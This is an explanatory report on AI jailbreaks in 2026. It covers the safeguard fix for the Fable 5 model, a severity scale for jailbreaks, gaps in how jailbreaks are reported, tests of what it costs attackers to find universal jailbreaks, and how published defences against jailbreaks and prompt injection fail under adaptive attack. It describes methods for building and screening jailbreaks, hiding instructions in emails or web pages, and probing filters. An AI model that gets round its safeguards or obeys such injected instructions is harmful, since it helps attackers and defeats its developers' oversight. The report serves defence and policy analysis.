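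The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies to one known technique and could be lower for new variations, because Peng's team had found that a retrained classifier stops fewer attacks once someone alters them. Fable 5's safeguards held in the broader independent tests that FAR.AI published on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

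The change also caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not quantify the increase, and users had already complained about the original safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out. Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The classifier does block the technique, so the first prediction was too pessimistic. But Moussouris was largely right about the effect on defenders, because an honest programmer and an attacker may ask for exactly the same repair.

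When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This makes a false positive less disruptive, because the programmer may still get a usable answer. But the fix also withholds less than a reader might infer from the 99% figure. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so a diverted user might still learn about the same flaws. The block helps in harder cases, where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

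### New reporting channels and commitments to the government

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

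It made four commitments to the US government, some of which extended existing work:

- Before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff to help them.
- It will notify officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test them.
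- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two most directly address what went wrong in June. Officials would hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic itself and could test the fix. Neither defines when the government may order a model offline. Anthropic wants legislation to set rules for that and apply them equally to all leading developers.

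### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

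Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
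| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores sets the level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while one that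 obtains a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, but assessors could still have raised the level because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is dangerous in itself.

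Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today. The model's output is the same in both cases, but every scanner already detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

The same rule would put Amazon's finding at or near CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But it might not have settled the argument in June, because an assessor who scored only the flaws in Amazon's report would find little or no gain, while one who tried the technique on harder code might find more. The baseline also moves, so if a rival's model starts giving the same help because its safeguards are poor, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on the scale even though nobody has fixed it.

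CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier. Three overlap heavily with Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, "depth", has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long task the model carries out on its own. This matters for cyberattacks, which often take many steps.

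Anthropic presented the CJS scale as an early draft and invited criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, put forward a CVSS-style rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. It was also a proposal, so four months after Anthropic's draft the industry was still working towards a common scale.

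## Who reports jailbreaks, and why do some go unfixed?

The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards could tell Anthropic directly, and their chief executive could raise the matter with the White House. Most people who discover a jailbreak have no such contacts. Some jailbreaks are never reported to a developer, and others are reported to only one of the developers whose models they affect. A developer that does receive a report usually decides alone how serious the jailbreak is and whether to act.

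### How developers learn of an attack

Before releasing a model, developers have their own red-teamers and outside firms look for jailbreaks. Government institutes also test models. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

Developers can search a deployed model's traffic for attacks. Sangfor's software, for example, looks for clusters of unusual conversations. Such searches can reveal jailbreaks that nobody would report, but they work only on hosted models and miss attacks that look ordinary. Developers also depend on outsiders. Some are paid through bounty programmes for finding flaws, while others test models independently, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard.

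Other people announce their jailbreaks on social media. According to SecurityWeek, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly after Fable 5's release in June to have "liberated" the model from its restrictions. At the end of that month, Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor, so it evidently disagreed about the severity. A public post can alert every developer at once, but outsiders can check the claim only if the post has enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak, and attackers can use that detail too.

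### Few places to send a report

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that independent researchers often have no safe way to report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, has found several universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both know the reporting process first-hand, but they would also benefit from better terms for testers.

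By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing the findings. Anyone who is turned down or refuses to sign has no official way to report such a jailbreak.

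Anthropic's newer HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure after the June suspension, because they see no sign that it reflects how dangerous the jailbreaks are. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have a safety reason for treating the two subjects differently. Software companies can fix a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no similar fix once a model has revealed a working recipe for a chemical weapon.

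Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. SpaceXAI tells researchers to email its safety team instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without writing back, but a researcher who hears nothing more cannot tell whether it is safe to publish.

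Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Its testimony is evidence that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

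Reports that get a reply can still stall because of disagreement over severity. Gleave says even FAR.AI, with its many contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't promise to act. Most developers don't publish their grading rules, so one company may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. Developers also advertise how well their models withstand red-teaming, which gives them a reason to rate successful attacks as less serious. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could make ratings easier to compare, but it covers only cyberattacks.

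### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google excludes jailbreaks from the reward programme for AI vulnerabilities that it launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google considered the programme the wrong format for jailbreaks and similar problems with a model's answers. Google argued that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and asked people to report them through its products.

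Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. Another form, for reporting unlawful content, carries a warning that submitting a report does not guarantee any action. Both forms deal with individual answers, so neither has a suitable place to explain a technique that could produce thousands of them.

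They also dispute that fixes have to take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The experiment by Peng's team, which retrained a classifier on as little as one example of each kind of attack, supports them. But Google may be thinking of a deeper problem, that models remain open to new techniques no matter how quickly developers block the old ones. Even then, a quick classifier update would protect users while the longer work continued.

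Google has a better argument against paying for each jailbreak than against accepting reports. Attackers can combine known techniques in so many ways that a company that paid for every working prompt could end up paying for many variations on the same few ideas. But this doesn't justify denying researchers a monitored inbox where they can explain a serious technique.

### Why developers want secrecy

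The main reason for an NDA is that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements last indefinitely and cover too much. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

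Cybersecurity researchers traditionally worked under an embargo instead. They kept a flaw from the public for a few months while the company repaired it, but could tell other affected companies privately. After the embargo, they could publish.

There is a good argument for keeping some jailbreak details secret for longer than that. A software patch usually removes the specific flaw, but a safeguard update may leave reworded versions of the jailbreak working, as Shen's team found with GPT-3.5. The same technique may also work on another company's model, or on copies of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

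These dangers justify withholding the prompts and the harmful answers, but not stopping a researcher from warning a second developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the bounty agreements do not clearly allow such warnings. If the researcher stays silent to be safe, one company can fix its model while its competitors remain exposed to an attack they don't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

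Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether it makes up for the restrictions on researchers.

Secrecy may also discourage reports. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon findings for Anthropic and earlier built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults, especially when payment is uncertain. Users of the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, though their comments can't establish how many capable testers stay away. Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people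 might sell jailbreaks on a black market.

### How CERT/CC handled jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software security flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes an advisory. It has used the same procedure for a few jailbreaks.

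On 16 December 2024 CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT-4o. Its staff had reproduced the attack several times and found that ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) appeared 45 days after the notification. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked the reporter.

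CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model. One also worked on Meta AI. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low-severity on its own, but thought the risk was greater because so many services shared the weakness. It notified five companies on 6 March 2025, but did not notify Meta until 18 March or X, which it listed as Grok's vendor, until 8 April. It published the advisory on 25 April.

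The advisory includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture and promised to keep improving its protections. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X contain no statement and list their status as "unknown". Yet elsewhere the advisory states that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It doesn't name these vendors or give test results from after the changes.

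Through this process, seven companies received a warning and the public learned of the problem within two months, which the bounty NDAs make difficult. But CERT/CC could not make the companies explain their fixes, and readers could not tell which services were still vulnerable. An advisory for ordinary software can usually list the version users should install. A hosted model can change without a visible new version, so users depend much more on what the company tells them.

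### A clearing house for jailbreaks

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standardised reports to every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later proposed an independent clearing house that would also grade jailbreaks and track the fixes.

A researcher would pass an identity check and submit a jailbreak to the clearing house at any time of year. Outside specialists would help check the harmful answers and rate their severity, using a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. It could also store shared examples for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers,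 and release figures on how long each model took to fix, which are missing from CERT/CC's advisory.

The clearing house would also hold a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, which attackers would want to steal. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, acknowledge this danger in any system that centralises reports. Their reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, reduces it by not storing reports centrally. A clearing house could not do the same if it kept examples for training classifiers. It would also rely on developers to join, pay and act on its warnings, unless a law required them to.

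FLARE-AI, a more modest project, makes it easier to send one report to many organisations. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that four, all run by AI developers, accepted reports only about the developer's own products. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most did not specifically ask for details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the model version or the product in which the person had used it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

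The tool's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs reports of such material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it shows only the relevant questions, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the models involved, but the reporter decides who receives it.

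CERT/CC can be one of those recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage reports. CERT/CC specialists review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. A researcher who knows of only one vulnerable model could therefore help protect others.

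FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers had tried early versions with security researchers, but had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes. The clearing house was still a proposal when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about it that August. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes the US government's Gold Eagle programme, which is also called a clearing house but is meant to coordinate the patching of software vulnerabilities.

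## Are jailbreaks becoming harder to find?

Many jailbreaks go unreported, so counting reports cannot show whether safeguards are improving. Researchers instead measure how much time or money a capable attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. By that measure, safeguards against biological misuse have improved markedly at several developers. Outside biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have made the clearest gains. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak for the flagship models of Google and SpaceXAI still cost less than $300 on average.

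### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer questions about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the older model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. For the newer one, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

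Both tests used the same subject and type of attacker, and the finished attacks worked about equally well, so a lower standard of success doesn't explain the roughly 40-fold difference in time. But the institute doesn't name the models or say whether one company made both, and some of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than changes over time. The attackers also spent the 10 minutes finding and applying someone else's attack, while the seven hours included inventing one. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

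The extra hours delay attackers but don't stop them. By the end of 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Delay still has some value. The institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts, and strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models gain the same abilities.

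The institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, although some researchers had hoped that greater intelligence alone would make models more resistant. It used data from a public attack competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot. The institute and Davies both credit the improvement in jailbreak resistance mainly to developers' investment in classifiers and safety training.

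Figures from 2026 don't show whether attack times are still rising. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier biology test, but the subject is different and the attackers may have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so attack times could stay the same even as safeguards get better.

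### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same attacks on every model. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues reported how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 responded to 1,500 attacks made from their 67 building blocks. Each attack used one of 23 core strategies to present the harmful request, such as placing it in a fictional technical document. Most also added elements such as a persona, a disguise for the text or a scripted follow-up message.

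A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, favouring building blocks that had worked well in the past without tailoring them to any model. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the 72 requests in each domain were for specific technical information, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

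Trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

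| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that experience helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more reliably.

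The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed relevant and contained enough of the harmful information. When the researchers compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If they missed jailbreaks at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

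Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The human check included 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same developers, and none was ultimately labelled a successful jailbreak. The reasoning settings did not give the two stronger models an advantage either. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and the researchers initially tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, and Grok and Gemini at high.

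### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages, which divide the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries candidate attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. In simplified form, the estimate is:

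expected cost = r × (c × n) / p

Here c is the price of one attempt, n is the average number of attempts per candidate, and p is the chance that a candidate passes every test. Dividing by p gives the expected cost because an attacker whose candidates each have a 2% chance of success will try 50 on average. The factor r raises the cost when many successful attacks are near-copies, because they represent fewer separate weaknesses.

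The attacker keeps n low by trying each candidate on eight requests and continuing only with those that succeed on at least half. Confirming that a survivor is universal takes 103 attempts in total, enough to make it unlikely that a weaker attack passed by luck. If a share s of candidates survives the first check, then:

n = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

Suppose an attempt costs $0.40 and 10% of candidates survive. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 attempts and costs $7. If 2% of candidates turn out to be universal, the attacker can expect to spend $350. If the successful attacks overlap enough to make r 1.5, the expected cost rises to $525.

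When no candidate succeeds, the observed value of p is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Even so, a long run of failures limits how large p could plausibly be. If 1% of attacks were universal, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random attacks would be only about 0.004%. If 0.3% were universal, the chance would be about 5%:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A search of 1,000 attacks with no successes therefore rules out success rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 candidates on average, and more at any lower rate. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding a successful attack, about $2,300 in the example. Timm and colleagues used their own costs and calculated a lower bound of about $14,200.

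This bound mostly reflects how extensive the search was. The researchers list the same $14,200 for every model and domain where they found nothing, so the bound can't be used to compare the strength of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If they had run twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled with no change to the models. It also applies only to the average cost of this kind of search, so an attacker who got lucky or had a better method could pay less.

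The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices, partly because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on the formula used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simple average, which gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and makes cyber the cheapest domain. The fuller estimate gives $206 and makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search succeeded against Grok. The order of the models was more stable, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

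### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. FAR.AI's result might seem to conflict with these findings, because it tested the model in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreaks.

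The two teams tested different things. The institute's experts could read the exact policy the safeguards enforced, see the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and learn immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this information. FAR.AI's attacks were static, so they did not change in response to refusals. OpenAI had also worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported before release, although the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

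The results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand a cheap search through known techniques but not skilled people who used inside information to adapt their attacks. They do not show how long equally skilled people would need to jailbreak it without that information. Similarly, Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's test but not the attacks by the institute's experts.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one requires repeated queries to the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many attacks and requests. They also did not have an expert spend days on one model, or test models using tools on long tasks. Their graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The researchers doubt that wrong answers would change the comparison, because the difference in the number of jailbreaks was so large.

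OpenAI's own testing shows how much more computing power a developer can devote to finding jailbreaks. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, success fell to 10.0%. Further fixes reduced it to zero, but only for this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

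### Which subjects and developers have improved

In both the institute's and FAR.AI's results, models were harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful subjects. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other subjects. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of its four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. The launch announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain is therefore too broad, at least for universal jailbreaks.

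The difference partly reflects where developers have placed filters. Timm and colleagues also sent their technical requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model began to answer:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% | 97% | 100% | 81% |
| Chemical | 39% | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
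| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

All four services filtered most biology requests, but only Anthropic and OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks. A service that filters few requests can still be well protected, because the model can refuse or another safeguard can stop the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons or explosives, even though its service blocked few of those requests at the start. But Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once when the researchers simply asked each one ten times.

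Biology may also be easier to defend than cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can block a subject more strictly when it has fewer harmless uses. Cybersecurity is harder to restrict without stopping harmless work, as Anthropic found when its new Fable 5 classifier blocked ordinary debugging. The strong cyber results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how easily another company could match them without frustrating programmers.

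Even within biology, some developers' models are harder to jailbreak than others'. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's recent model and about five hours for another's. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the advantage extends beyond each company's newest model.

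Open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, have improved less, according to the institute. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry group that develops tests for AI, measures how well the models themselves resist known attacks. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, from hate to weapons of mass destruction, then gave them the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play, which the first DAN prompts used more than three years earlier, was among the most effective techniques.

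The average combines very different results for smaller and larger models. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller models, which implies almost no average change in the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in 2023. The benchmark left the models' parameters unchanged, so it does not cover attacks that remove refusals through further training.

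## Can updates keep up with attackers who adapt?

Fixed defences have usually failed when researchers let attackers study them and revise their attacks, and no update has yet made a model immune to jailbreaks. Updates can still make a working jailbreak harder to develop and shorten the time it works, and a company that hosts a model can often notice attempts to develop a jailbreak. Whether that is enough depends on whether the developer wants to prevent every jailbreak or to limit serious misuse.

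### The argument that attackers have the advantage

Each of these claims is partly true: a developer has to release a defence before anyone attacks it, and attackers can then probe it repeatedly, need only one attempt to succeed, and can choose from more wordings than anyone could list.

Having to commit to a defence before the attacker moves is a serious disadvantage if the defence never changes, as with the refusal training in a downloaded open-weight model. The developer of a hosted model, however, can retrain a classifier on a handful of examples once it knows about an attack, and the attacker then faces a defence they have not studied. Moving second therefore helps the attacker mainly until the developer learns of the attack.

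How much attackers learn from probing depends on what they can see. An ordinary user may learn only that a request was blocked, while the government experts who broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards could also read the monitoring model's reasoning. Probing a hosted model also leaves a record with the developer, but testing an open-weight model on one's own computer does not.

An attacker needs only one successful jailbreak if a single answer can do great harm, but in a long cyberattack, the attacker has to avoid detection in every exchange. Suppose an attack takes 20 exchanges, each with a 95% chance of raising no alarm. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through all 20 unnoticed only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The real odds are probably better for the attacker, because exchanges that use the same jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together. An alarm also helps only if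 someone acts on it in time.

The claim about wordings has theoretical support. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard assumptions from cryptography to argue that filters for prompts and answers can face computational barriers they cannot overcome. This rules out a general guarantee but does not establish how hard a particular filter is to beat. The argument also concerns filters that cannot look inside the model, so it does not directly cover probes that read a model's internal signals. Training on many variants helps a classifier recognise some new wordings, so it does not need a complete list, but an adaptive attacker looks for the ones it still misses.

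### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against such attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences in the original tests, which had used static attacks or automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence.

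Only two of the 12 defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks. The other ten targeted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for a user. The two problems involve different attackers, but the defences use similar methods.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% of attacks succeeded |
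| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% succeeded |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% to 94% succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | Up to 95% succeeded against one, and the other failed in every test |

The two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. One added an optimised instruction to the prompt, and up to 98% of attacks succeeded against it. The other trained the model to resist harmful requests, and every attack succeeded against it. One of the prompt injection defences stopped all but 2% of static attacks but failed against 96% of adaptive ones.

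Keeping a defence's design secret helped somewhat. Against one of the hidden checks, 76% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The researchers also ran a prompt injection competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 had a 75% success rate, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

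The choice of model mattered too. Automated attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence, while the static attacks never worked. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would have raised those rates.

These results are strong evidence that a low success rate for static attacks is a poor predictor of how often adaptive ones succeed. They are weaker evidence about updates, because none of the defences changed during the tests and nobody closed the attackers' accounts. The researchers allowed a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Most of the defences were single research designs, whereas a flagship commercial model has several layers of defence.

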